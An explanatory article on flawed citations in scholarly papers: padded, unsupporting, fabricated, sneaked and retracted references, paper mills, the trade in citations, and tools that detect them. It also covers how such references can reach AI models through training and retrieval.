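# Padded, irrelevant and invented citations in scholarly papers, and their effect on AI models trained on them

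## What references do and how they go wrong

A scholarly paper ends with a list of references, the earlier publications that its authors drew on. Each entry gives names, a title, a year and a place of publication, and short markers in the text link sentences to entries. Some lists contain entries that do not belong there: works that are irrelevant to the paper, do not support the sentence that cites them, have since been withdrawn by a journal, or do not exist. Some of these entries come from paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts, authorship or citations to researchers. Others come from careless authors, and a growing number come from language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next. Language models also learn from scholarly papers, and AI research assistants search those papers for answers. A bad reference can therefore pass from a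 paper into an AI system and then into another paper.

### What a reference list is for

When scholars explain what references do, they usually name credit first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1973 that scientists cite one another because they think credit is due and hope to earn some themselves. *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017) contrasts this with a 1977 paper by Gilbert, who regarded citations as tools for persuasion. Both descriptions seem right about some references. A citation can persuade readers even if the citing author never opened the cited work.

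References also let readers check a claim against its source. This works only if the source exists and contains what the writer attributes to it, and few readers have time to check every entry in a long list.

Counting citations has done more than any other use of references to create a market in them. A work's citation count is the number of later works that list it. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, and one more citation to the fourth paper and four more to the fifth would raise it to 5. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations that its recent articles receive in a year. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, write that hardly any institution now evaluates research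 without citation analysis, and Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023) adds that funders use the counts to share out money. Counts also affect what people read, since Google Scholar, the most familiar search engine for papers, lists how often and how recently other works have cited a document among its ranking factors.

### Identifiers, databases and retraction notices

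To count citations, a database must match differently typed entries for the same paper. The usual aid is the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher registers for a paper and that links to its current location online. Biomedical papers often also have a PubMed ID, a number from the index run by the United States National Library of Medicine. Neither code is evidence of a paper's quality. Open Pharma's *Scholarly records in Crossref* describes a DOI as a lasting link, not a mark of quality.

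Most scholarly publishers register their DOIs with Crossref, a membership organisation. With each DOI, the publisher sends metadata (the paper's title, authors and date, and often its reference list). Crossref's *Metadata Retrieval* puts the total at 185 million records. Crossref adds some links between records by automatic matching, but it does not clean up what its members send. In *Sneaked references*, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2023) call this a security breach in the flow of information, because the services that use the records trust them.

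Those services include Dimensions, a commercial database, and OpenAlex, a free one. Web of Science and Scopus are older subscription indexes. Semantic Scholar, a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, also extracts references from the text of papers, as Google Scholar does. Their counts for the same paper can differ considerably. According to *OpenAlex* (2025), OpenAlex keeps a reference only if it also has a record of the cited work, whereas Web of Science and Scopus create a secondary entry for a cited work that they do not index. In a search of OpenAlex, 64% of records had no references. Google Scholar is more inclusive and can show a cited work as a search result even when the work is not online, as the librarian Katherine Hooker explains.

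A reference list can gain false references and lose real ones as it passes through this system. Besançon and colleagues followed one paper whose PDF had seven references. The publisher had registered 47 with Crossref, those seven plus 40 to unrelated publications. Dimensions showed 13, none of them from the original seven.

Preprint servers such as arXiv and bioRxiv post manuscripts before peer review, so a reference to a preprint may point to work that no referee has read. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for editors, reserves retraction for content so flawed that its findings cannot be relied on, according to the standard quoted in *Amending the Scientific Record*. The Retraction Watch Database held more than 66,000 retractions in July 2026, according to Retraction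 Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

A retraction notice and the paper it retracts are separate documents, and the link between them often fails. Under COPE's revised guidelines, publishers should keep notices outside paywalls, and Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* mentions notices that give no reason. Software can also miss retractions. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a thread on the forum of the reference manager Zotero, a user described an article that its publisher had marked as retracted on Crossref in December 2025 but that Zotero still displayed without a warning months later.

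### Training and retrieval

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict what follows a stretch of text. The parameters start out random. During training, a program takes a passage from the training corpus, the collection of text the model learns from, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Mathematically, it reduces the average of −log p over the corpus, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Developers repeat this across trillions of tokens, then train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers.

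A trained model retains patterns from its training text, and exact wording mainly where a passage appeared many times. Predicting text doesn't involve checking whether a sentence is true or a reference exists, so the model learns from an invented reference the same way it learns from any other text.

Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. The system turns the question into a search, fetches documents from the web or a scholarly database, and adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from that input, and its parameters don't change.

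A flawed paper can affect an AI assistant's answers through training or retrieval. In training, it is one document among billions, so its influence is usually tiny, but that influence lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model, even if the journal retracts the paper in the meantime. In retrieval, a single paper can determine an answer if it ranks high enough in the search, but the harm stops once the search service removes the paper or the assistant heeds a warning about it.

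### One paragraph, five flawed references

Take an invented paper on how hospital nurses sleep, with this paragraph in its introduction:

> Scheduling under constraints is an active field, as Marrow's 2016 study of cement deliveries shows. Blue light in the evening delays sleep in nurses, as Tilby found in 2012. Okonjo and Feld confirmed the delay in a 2019 trial with 240 nurses. Amber glasses remove the delay entirely, as Prewitt showed in 2010.

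A reader can see four references here. The publisher has registered five.

Marrow's study is a padded reference, a real but irrelevant work that the authors cited to lengthen their reference list or raise a citation count. A reader sees a genuine paper with a working link and may wonder why a paper on cement is cited. A citation database adds one to Marrow's count because it doesn't record relevance. A language model may pick up a faint association between nursing rotas and cement lorries, which is probably harmless in a single case. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) lists reasons for citing that include showing that one knows the subject and hoping that the cited author will return the favour. Bornmann and Leibel describe a similar category, "perfunctory" citations, which are routine mentions that add nothing substantive to the argument but can be on topic.

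Tilby's paper is real and on topic, but Tilby studied teenagers and never mentioned nurses. This makes it an unsupporting reference, a real work cited for a claim that it does not make or does not support. The entry looks correct, so only a reader who opens Tilby's paper will notice the problem. The database counts the citation like any other. A model that trains on the paragraph is trained on a false statement attributed to a respectable source, and an assistant that retrieves the paragraph but not Tilby's paper may repeat both the statement and the citation. Medical researchers call this a quotation error. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) separates major errors from minor ones. One major error is a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome whose sources did not mention the condition. A minor one gives "42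 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A misspelled author or a wrong page number is a different and less serious fault, because the reader can usually still find the right work.

The trial by Okonjo and Feld never took place. Its citation is a non-existent reference, an entry for a work that was never published. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, call such entries hallucinated, and other writers call them fabricated. The reader sees plausible surnames and a precise sample size, but a search for the title finds nothing, or the DOI leads to an error page. The named author may be a real person. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a paper that criticised post-publication peer review websites and cited an article attributed to Ivan Oransky, Retraction Watch's cofounder, who had not written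 it. Whether a non-existent reference is counted as a citation depends on the database. OpenAlex should drop the reference because it has no record of the work, but Web of Science may log it. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 citations in Web of Science to one imaginary article, "The art of writing a scientific article". For a language model, the main worry is repetition, since a false entry that many papers copy looks in the corpus much like a well-known work. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) mentions a case in which 16 independent papers carried the same fabricated citation.

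The fifth is a sneaked reference, which appears in the metadata that the publisher registers for the paper but not in the paragraph or the printed reference list. Suppose it points to an article on crop yields in the same publisher's journal. A database that relies on Crossref records a citation to that article. A model that trains only on the paper's text learns nothing from the sneaked reference, but the extra citation can raise the crop article in a search ranking that uses citation counts, making an assistant more likely to retrieve it. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, documented 80,205 sneaked references in the records of a single journal, the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*, all citing that same journal. One article received 6,059 of them. The databases did not record every one, but OpenAlex showed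 about 1,800 citations for the article and Dimensions about 1,700.

Prewitt's paper exists and does report that amber glasses work, but the journal retracted it in 2013 because Prewitt had made up the data. The reader sees an ordinary entry unless the link or a reference manager shows the retraction, and the database counts the citation as usual. A training corpus may contain the original paper, a hundred later papers that repeat the finding, and perhaps one short retraction notice, so most of the text on the subject supports the retracted finding. Citing a retracted paper is not always a mistake. The retraction may have come after the citing paper appeared, or the citing paper may be discussing the retraction.

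### Fraud, pressure, haste and software

Readers can seldom tell from a flawed reference what caused the flaw. An author may have bought a padded reference from a paper mill, or added it because a reviewer asked for it and refusing seemed risky. Besançon and colleagues list such requests from reviewers and editors among the best-known ways to manipulate citations.

Many faulty references result from haste. In 2003 Simkin and Roychowdhury traced misprints that spread from one reference list to another. According to *sciwrite-lint*, they estimated that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other lists without reading the original. A shared misprint is good evidence that an author copied the entry, but the author may also have read the paper, so the estimate is open to some doubt. The publisher Elsevier made up the phantom article on scientific writing to show authors how to format a reference.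 It was in the template for conference papers, and some authors forgot to delete it. Harzing could open 12 of the 20 most-cited papers that Web of Science listed as citing it. In eight of them, the phantom reference supported a statement on an unrelated subject. Harzing suspected that numbered references and a fault in typesetting software had caused this, but could not confirm it.

Software can misdirect citations without any author's involvement. Tamás Kriváchy reported in *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (2025) that many citations meant for other articles were going to the first article of a journal's volume. Crossref found about 150,000 wrong links. The journals number their articles instead of their pages, but the faulty references gave "1" as the first page, and Crossref's matching program did not detect the inconsistency. Crossref's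 *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links* attributes roughly 75% of the errors to that program and 25% to publishers' metadata. Kriváchy had referred to millions of scientists losing citations. That is hard to reconcile with 150,000 links, though Crossref counted only the links in its own database.

Sneaked references can be accidental, although they look like the clearest case of fraud. Besançon and colleagues found that the *International Journal of Laser Dentistry* had registered exactly 155 references for every article. Each article's real references had overwritten the top of a fixed list and left the rest in place, most probably because of a pasting error. The investigation of the larger case began with an article that had 237 citations three months after publication. It contained tortured phrases, which are established terms garbled by automatic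 paraphrasing, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". The researchers could not tell from the data whether manipulation or a malfunction was responsible. Crossref wrote to the publisher, concluded from the replies that the manipulation was deliberate, and began to revoke the publisher's membership.

Automatic screening can also flag more sound references than flawed ones when the base rate, the share of references that are flawed, is low. Suppose that one reference in 1,000 does not exist, and that a checker catches every such reference but also flags 1% of sound ones. Among 100,000 references, it will flag the 100 that do not exist and 999 sound ones (false positives). Besançon and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared the lengths of printed and registered reference lists for 47 million articles. About 4.2 million articles appeared to have too many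 registered references, but their program had missed, among other things, references that authors had placed in supplementary files.

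## Paper mills and the trade in citations

### From order to published paper

Paper mills have customers because employers count publications. A customer may be a hospital doctor who needs papers for a promotion and has little time for research. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let somebody else write one for them, or written one for somebody else. The question also covered favours between colleagues, so the share who had paid a mill is probably lower.

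The mill first needs a manuscript, and the cheapest way to get one is to use a template. A writer keeps the premade sentences and swaps in another gene, drug or type of cancer. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) lists typical traces of this work, such as wrong reagents, reused figures and sections that do not fit together. Other manuscripts copy a published article. In a newer method, the mill searches a public data set for some correlation to report, often with a language model's help. *Shining the Spotlight* (Nissen, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) calls businesses that do this "paper mines".

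Next the mill sells places on the list of authors. The best evidence on prices comes from Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026), in *BuyTheBy*, who collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses, each apparently operating from or registered in a different country. Three advertised on the messaging app Telegram and four on their own websites. The researchers saved some of the pages repeatedly, so the data contain 51,812 dated prices for 20,598 positions. These are the latest asking prices for the first five places on an article:

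| Place in author list | Positions | Median (US dollars) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,206 | 788 | 57 | 5,631 |
| Second | 4,376 | 676 | 54 | 5,068 |
| Third | 4,397 | 570 | 48 | 4,505 |
| Fourth | 2,995 | 560 | 42 | 3,379 |
| Fifth | 1,618 | 420 | 36 | 1,800 |

The medians depend heavily on one Russian firm, which placed 69% of the advertisements. The researchers also picked sellers whose advertisements were easy to process, and nobody knows what buyers paid. Prices also change quickly. An Indian seller's median price for first authorship of a textbook fell from about 180 dollars to 84 between June and December 2022. The seller also offered shares in patents, editorships of textbooks and a "national" award. *BuyTheBy* has no product category for packages of citations.

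Mills know that researchers monitor them, and the Russian firm added 17,763 fake contracts to its website after it noticed. The researchers recognised the fakes because the purchase button did not work. Some sellers name the target journal, while others promise only that a particular database indexes it. The published article often appears somewhere other than the advertised journal, and mills change the text to make the article harder to trace.

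Byrne, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, point out that a mill can send one manuscript to several journals at once. Most submissions fail, according to *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes*. Some get through because the reviewers are careless, and others because the journal lets authors suggest reviewers and the suggested reviewer is a member of the mill with an invented e-mail address. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* mentions that the price of an author's place rises after a paper is accepted.

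A mill can also bribe a journal's editor. One editor reported being offered 3,000 dollars for each accepted paper. Selling five author places at the median prices above brings in 3,014 dollars, so a mill could hardly afford that bribe except on its more expensive papers.

Richardson and colleagues looked for compromised editors at *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each article. For each of 18,329 editors, they compared the number of accepted papers that were later retracted with the number expected by chance, given how retraction rates varied over time. They did the same for papers that drew comments on PubPeer, a site where readers report problems. They also looked for authors whose papers went to the flagged editors unusually often. Together, these checks identified 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its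 retracted ones. About 6% of the articles they handled were retracted (roughly 210 of 3,600), compared with about 0.2% for all other editors.

Some of this concentration follows from the method, which selected editors partly for their retractions. The journal may also have scrutinized editors it already suspected more closely. But bad luck is unlikely to explain why 25 of the 45 had themselves written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted, or why one group sent most of their own submissions to one another. *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) describes this as collusion between editors and authors.

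Brokers connect mills with journals. The Academic Research and Development Association, for example, listed journals in which it could guarantee publication. Databases penalize bad journals by no longer indexing them, but Richardson and colleagues conclude that such brokers evade this penalty. Publishers sometimes respond on a large scale. Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals after buying its competitor Hindawi.

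### Buying citations

A paper counts for more on a CV if other papers cite it, and mills already control papers in which they can place references. Eggleton (2026), who heads research integrity at IOP Publishing, reports in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here’s how we’re tackling it* that mills increasingly offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 citations within a set time. Eggleton suspects that mills are turning to citations because authors can use language models instead of paying somebody to write. The mills put the references into papers they produce, or have editors and reviewers who work for them insert the references into other people's papers.

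Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, showed that fake papers can inflate a researcher's citation count. They invented a scientist at an invented university, had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news under that name, and posted the papers on three preprint servers. The papers cited only one another. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and ranked the scientist 36th among researchers on fake news. It also listed non-existent papers that appeared only in the reference lists of the other papers. One server, Authorea, deleted the articles after two weeks, but their citations stayed on Google Scholar.

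The team then wrote to a website advertising an "H-index & Citations Booster". The seller asked $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. The researchers bought 50 and named ten of the invented scientist's papers to be cited. Four papers containing the references appeared within 33 days and a fifth after 40 days. The first four were in one special issue of a chemistry journal, although they discussed the politics of fake news. All five papers had padded reference lists. In two, the text mentioned none of the entries, and in the other three it left out 69%, 73% and 90% of them.

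One purchase from one seller proves that citations are for sale, but it doesn't show how many people buy them. To investigate this, the team looked at other papers in the same journal from the first half of 2023. They linked any two that shared a reference, then searched the resulting clusters for authors who kept reappearing. They found 11 suspicious authors in five clusters. In one cluster, eight papers all cited the same 33 works by one author.

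They also proposed a measure for individual researchers, the c²-index. It is the largest number n such that n papers each cite the researcher at least n times. Some Nobel laureates score above 40, because papers in their field cite much of their work. The team therefore multiplied the index by the share of a researcher's citations that come in bulk this way. An index of 40 and a share of 10% give an adjusted score of 4. No laureate had an adjusted score above 2, while four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5. In a database of over 200 million papers, another 481 researchers scored at least 5.

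The adjusted score has been tested on only four scandals, and it would miss someone who buys a modest number of citations. Suppose a researcher with 450 ordinary citations buys the 50-citation package, spread evenly over five papers, and no other paper cites the researcher more than a few times. The index is 5, the bulk share is 10%, and the adjusted score is only 0.5. The search for shared references is more likely to find this buyer, provided the seller puts the same references into several papers.

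Google Scholar has long been open to manipulation through fake documents. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2012), in *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, put six documents by an invented author on a university website, which added 774 citations to 129 papers. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, found no sign of a fix. This matters because people who hire scientists use the site. In Ibrahim and colleagues' survey of ten leading universities, over 60% of respondents who considered citations used Google Scholar as their main source, although only 574 of more than 30,000 recipients replied.

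It can be very hard to find out who ordered a set of citations, and a high count of planted citations is poor evidence that the person cited ordered them. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found a network of fake preprints after following up a new citation of her work. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* reports that somebody had used language models to rephrase genuine research and had added unrelated references. According to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, the researchers who gained the most citations denied any involvement and said they had reported the articles to publishers themselves.

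### Reviewers, editors and friendly journals

Some authors pad their reference lists because a reviewer or editor asks them to. A reviewer may recommend acceptance "after the authors discuss the following recent work" and list five of the reviewer's own articles. In what Nissen and colleagues call review mills, reviewers take on assignments in bulk, write vague comments and press authors to cite the reviewers' work or other mill papers. An editor can ask for citations of the journal, which raises its impact factor. According to Liu in *Unmasking and Combating Publishing Malpractices 2*, the Committee on Publication Ethics counts excessive citation of the publishing journal as manipulation when its sole purpose is to raise citation counts.

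Journals can also trade citations. Suppose a journal's 200 recent articles receive 400 citations in a year, which gives it an impact factor of 2. If another journal adds 100 citations to those articles, the impact factor rises to 2.5. The first journal then cites the second in return, and neither journal's self-citations increase. Researchers call such groups citation cartels and look for them by finding journals that cite each other more than their sizes would predict, although honest journals in a small field can show much the same pattern.

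Eggleton makes a similar point about individual authors, who may be among the few people in a specialised field to have written anything worth citing. IOP Publishing sees odd patterns but rarely an agreement or a payment, and the authors it questions all say they were careless. Since 2025 the Committee on Publication Ethics has listed citation manipulation among the forms of compromised publication process that can justify retraction. This gives editors a clearer rule, though they still have to establish what happened.

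### Sneaked references, step by step

Sneaked references appear in a paper's metadata but not in the paper itself, so nobody needs to persuade or pay the author. The author submits a paper with an honest reference list, and the journal publishes it unchanged. When the publisher registers the DOI, somebody with access to the metadata adds entries to the list sent to Crossref. They can also add them later, because Crossref accepts updated files. Crossref takes in the file automatically, and databases that rely on it, such as Dimensions and OpenAlex, count the extra citations. Google Scholar does not count them because it extracts references from the papers themselves, so someone who wants to inflate a Google Scholar profile posts fake papers instead.

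That difference exposed the first known case. In 2022 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac noticed a recent paper with 107 citations but only 62 downloads. Google Scholar, which usually shows more citations than other databases, showed one. Cabanac and colleagues then examined three journals from the same publisher. Retraction Watch reported that they found 5,978 of 65,836 registered references, about 9%, were extra citations benefiting two researchers.

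The later case of the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology* was larger. Besançon and colleagues documented 80,205 sneaked references there, spread over 2,782 Crossref records, an average of 29 each. The first 14 affected records, all from 14 March 2024, had one each, but by October some had 71. Most of the articles that benefited received a single extra citation, which fits an aim of promoting the journal better than one of promoting particular authors.

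The team used this case to compare three ways of detecting sneaked references. The simplest compares the number of references in the registered list with the number in the PDF. Grobid, the program that extracted references from the PDFs, skips some entries, so the printed lists looked too short and the method overestimated the number of sneaked references by 7%. For one article it was wrong by 465 references.

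A second method finds the last printed reference in the registered list and treats everything after it as sneaked. If Grobid misses the end of the printed list, the method treats genuine references as sneaked, which happened with 2,032 entries. In 173 other records, Grobid's last entry matched nothing in the registered list, sometimes because it was part of an author's biography. Without a correction, the method would have missed 3,176 sneaked references in those records. The researchers could correct both faults because they already knew that every sneaked reference pointed to the same journal, which they would not know in a new case.

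The third method searches the whole text of the PDF for each registered reference and scores the closest match from 0 to 100. A reference that scores below 60 is probably sneaked. The method found 80,909 sneaked references, within 1% of the second method's total, although the two disagreed on 233 of 3,186 articles. It seems the best of the three for a new case because it does not depend on where the extra entries are. However, it works only if the publisher registered the wording of each reference and not only its DOI.

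Nobody has yet run the better methods on the whole literature. As a shortcut, the team looked for duplicate references, which sometimes accompany sneaked ones. They found 4.4 million duplicates among 991 million reference entries at Crossref, then looked for authors who gained from them unusually often in one journal. Their search led back to the 2022 case and to the laser dentistry journal, whose extra references were probably an accident. How much sneaked references distort citation counts overall is still unknown.

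### How common mill papers are

Mills do not publish their sales, so researchers estimate the number of mill papers from features that the known ones share. Scancar and colleagues trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to distinguish retracted cancer papers from mills from presumably genuine ones by their titles and abstracts. The model flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The share flagged each year rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, and it passed 10% in 2022 even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

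The share of flagged papers is not the share of mill papers. Some flags are false positives, and the model misses some mill papers. If its error rates are known, one can correct for both:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (share of mill papers caught − false positive rate)

The researchers tested the model on two sets of papers that were not in its training data. The internal set came from the same sources as the training papers, and the external set used suspected mill papers collected by experts on image manipulation. The last two columns below show the 9.87% after the correction.

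| Test set | Mill papers caught | Controls wrongly flagged | Corrected share of mill papers | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) | 6.7% | 41% |
| External | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) | 10.4% | 8% |

Most of the difference comes from the 12 errors in the internal set. With six errors, the first corrected share would be 9.1%. Scancar and colleagues say that about 30% of flags would be false if 10% of cancer papers came from mills. That figure fits the internal error rates. But with those rates and a true share of 10%, the model would have flagged 12.6% of papers, and it flagged 9.87%.

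The controls raise a more serious doubt. They came from leading journals such as *Cell*, from Scandinavian institutions and, in the training set, from highly cited Taiwanese work. The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from China, but it may wrongly flag honest, formulaic papers from provincial hospitals more often than either test suggests, because they resemble mill papers more than the controls do.

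The mill papers that the model missed are little evidence for or against bias. Of these papers, 90% had Chinese first authors, against 47% of all the test papers, and the researchers argue that a model that simply reacted to Chinese writing would not miss so many. But half of the test papers were controls, and probably few of those had Chinese first authors, so roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have had them. A share of 90% among the missed papers is then about what one would expect.

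A flag is therefore a reason to check a paper, but it does not prove that its authors did anything wrong. The model may be mistaken, the paper may be honest work that a mill later copied, or its author may have learned to write from mill papers. Three journals use the model on new submissions, and a person makes every decision.

Other estimates vary widely. Scancar and colleagues cite 3% for biology and medicine as a whole, and *Beyond genuine collaboration* gives a range of 3–15% of the biomedical literature, depending on the field and how strict the method is. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* puts mill manuscripts at 2% of all submissions to journals, which is not directly comparable with estimates for published papers because journals reject many of these manuscripts. For cancer research, 5–10% seems plausible, but a better set of controls could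 change that estimate considerably.

There is better agreement that the number has grown fast. Richardson and colleagues assembled 32,786 suspected mill papers from experts' lists and a search for tortured phrases. Times Higher Education's *‘Sophisticated global networks’ undermining science, finds study* reports that suspected mill papers double every 18 months and all papers every 15 years. ZME Science's *A massive fraud ring is publishing thousands of fake studies* reports that retractions double every 3.5 years. Over ten years, these rates would multiply suspected mill papers by about 100, retractions by 7 and all papers by 1.6.

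Part of the rise may come from people looking harder, because a paper enters the collection only when somebody suspects it. The rise cannot continue at this rate for long. In the cancer study, the number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Publishers may have been having some success, mills may have moved to new templates that the model does not recognise, or PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers.

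### What mill papers cite, and who cites them

If mills sell citations and place them in the papers they produce, those papers should cite one another. Candal-Pedreira, Guerra-Tort and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Retracted papers originating from paper mills*. They examined 416 mill papers retracted in 2022, along with 14,411 of their references and 8,479 later papers that cited them. Of the 416, 169 (41%) cited at least one retracted paper, and 178 (43%) were cited by at least one. Most of these other retractions also involved mills or suspected mills.

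A paper counts toward those percentages if its list contains even one retracted paper, and the median list had 35 entries. Counted by entry, only 2.0% of the references and 3.7% of the citing papers were retracted. Nearly half of the references were to journals in the top quarter of their field. Mill papers mostly cite the ordinary literature, which makes sense if they are meant to pass for ordinary papers.

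Even 2.0% is a hundred times the overall retraction rate of about 2 in 10,000 that the study quotes. This comparison exaggerates the effect, since most of the papers came from Chinese hospitals and universities and many were on cancer, where retractions are more common. The study had no control group of similar papers that were never retracted, so it cannot show how much of the excess is due to mills. It probably also missed many mill papers that no journal had retracted. When the researchers included all references and citing papers, retracted or not, they found one connected group of 2,530 papers, but honest papers on a shared topic would also form connected groups.

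The pattern may still help detect mill papers. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues describe an earlier detector that checked only whether authors had a hospital affiliation and a non-institutional e-mail address. Its designers then added a check for whether more than 10% of a paper's references were to other mill papers, and false positives fell from 44% to 37%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A paper mill detection model based on citation manipulation paradigm*, trained a classifier on each paper's position in a citation network and the wording of its title. It was right 81.85% of the time on their own data set, which is not accurate enough for routine screening. If it were equally accurate on mill papers and honest ones, and 3% of papers came from mills, only about one in eight of the papers it flagged would be from a mill.

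Co-authorship patterns can also help identify mill papers. According to *Beyond genuine collaboration*, people linked to mill papers tend to have co-authors who have not written with one another. This would happen if strangers bought places on the same paper, whereas members of a real laboratory usually publish together in many combinations.

### Do fraudulent papers pad their lists?

In 2016 Markowitz and Hancock suggested that extra references helped make fraudulent papers harder to check. They had found that these papers were harder to read than genuine ones.

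In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) repeated the comparison with 800 papers retracted for fraud and 800 controls from the same journals and years, nearly all matched on topic too. The fraudulent papers were again more obscure on a combined measure of jargon, abstract wording and similar features. But contrary to the theory, they had slightly fewer references than the controls. The difference was a tenth of a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale (p = 0.023), too small to notice in any single paper.

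These were cases of invented or manipulated data, which language models identified by sorting the retraction notices by cause. Some probably came from paper mills, but the sample cannot show how long a typical mill paper's reference list is. Unlike someone who invents data for their own paper, someone who sells citations has a particular reason to cite strangers. Ibrahim and colleagues found a paper of three double-spaced pages with more than 200 references, 167 of them to a single author who had not written it.

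Markowitz also counted references without checking whether they were relevant. A mill that has sold ten citations can replace ten genuine references with them without making the list longer.

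## Tortured phrases and how they are found

A paper mill or a hurried author can avoid most of the writing by copying someone else's text. But many journals run submissions through plagiarism checkers, which look for strings of words from earlier publications. Tortured phrases are a side effect of getting copied text past these checkers.

### From copied sentence to tortured phrase

The usual tool is a text spinner, a website that replaces words with synonyms. Take this invented sentence from a computer science paper:

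> We train a deep neural network on big data to reduce the mean square error.

A spinner might turn it into this:

> We train a profound neural organization on huge information to lessen the mean square blunder.

The two sentences share no string longer than three words, so a checker that looks for matches of five words or more finds nothing. Replacing "reduce" with "lessen" does no harm, because the two words mean much the same. But "neural network", "big data" and "mean square error" are fixed terms, and replacing a word in any of them produces nonsense.

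Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) found all three garbled terms in published papers and list them in *Tortured phrases*. When they put correct terms into Spinbot, a free spinner, it returned the garbled versions. It also turned "artificial intelligence" into "man-made brainpower" and "computerized reasoning".

One of their cases is a logistics paper in the Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Its review of earlier work seems to consist of other people's abstracts, spun one after another. An abstract on classifying Turkish tweets reported accuracies of 89.97% for banking and 84.02% for football. The copy has the same percentages, but "random forest", a common classification method, has become "arbitrary timberland", and general tweets have become "the overall mumble". The paper also expands abbreviations wrongly, turning CNN (convolutional neural network) into "Cable News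 Network" and the delivery company UPS into "Uninterruptible Power Supply".

Spinning can also garble a reference list. Another paper in the journal cites works on a "counterfeit neural organization", with links that are dead or lead to unrelated publications. One entry lists W. Melody, W. Tune and W. Song as authors, which looks like one surname and two synonyms for it. Some references that seem not to exist may therefore be garbled entries for real papers, though readers still can't find the papers from them.

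Cabanac and colleagues at first suspected that the tortured phrases came from language models. They ran 389 abstracts that the journal had accepted within 30 days through a detector for text written by GPT-2, an early language model. The detector gave 81% of them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3% of 139,236 Elsevier abstracts from the same year. But 36% of a small set of Chinese abstracts translated into English with Google Translate also scored that high, so machine translation could also explain a high score.

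Cabanac now attributes tortured phrases to spinners, programs that automatically reword text. He could reproduce the phrases with Spinbot but not with language models, according to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*. The publisher Sage had attributed the phrases in one retracted paper to a language model, although the paper appeared nine months before ChatGPT. Sage later corrected its retraction notice.

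### The Problematic Paper Screener

Cabanac and colleagues search for these phrases with a free website, the Problematic Paper Screener (2021). It uses a list of fingerprints, which are search terms that should seldom occur in sound papers, each paired with the term it probably replaced. The list had 276 tortured phrases in October 2021, according to *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022). The list has since grown. The screener's undated *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* has 6,545, and Retraction Watch reported more than 8,000 in February 2026. Readers suggest new phrases, and the administrators add those likely to produce few false positives.

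Every week a program searches for the fingerprints in Dimensions, which covers about 130 million publications. Some fingerprints are a single phrase. Others require two terms in the same paper, such as "bosom" and "breast", or exclude a known legitimate use. Some match words within a set distance of one another, so an extra word between them doesn't prevent a match.

A single match is weak evidence of a problem. A search for papers containing both "surface region" and "surface area" finds 38,686, most of which are presumably fine. The Problematic Paper Screener therefore flags only papers with at least five tortured phrases, or with one obvious case such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". Flagged papers make up 3% of all papers with any match, according to the screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*.

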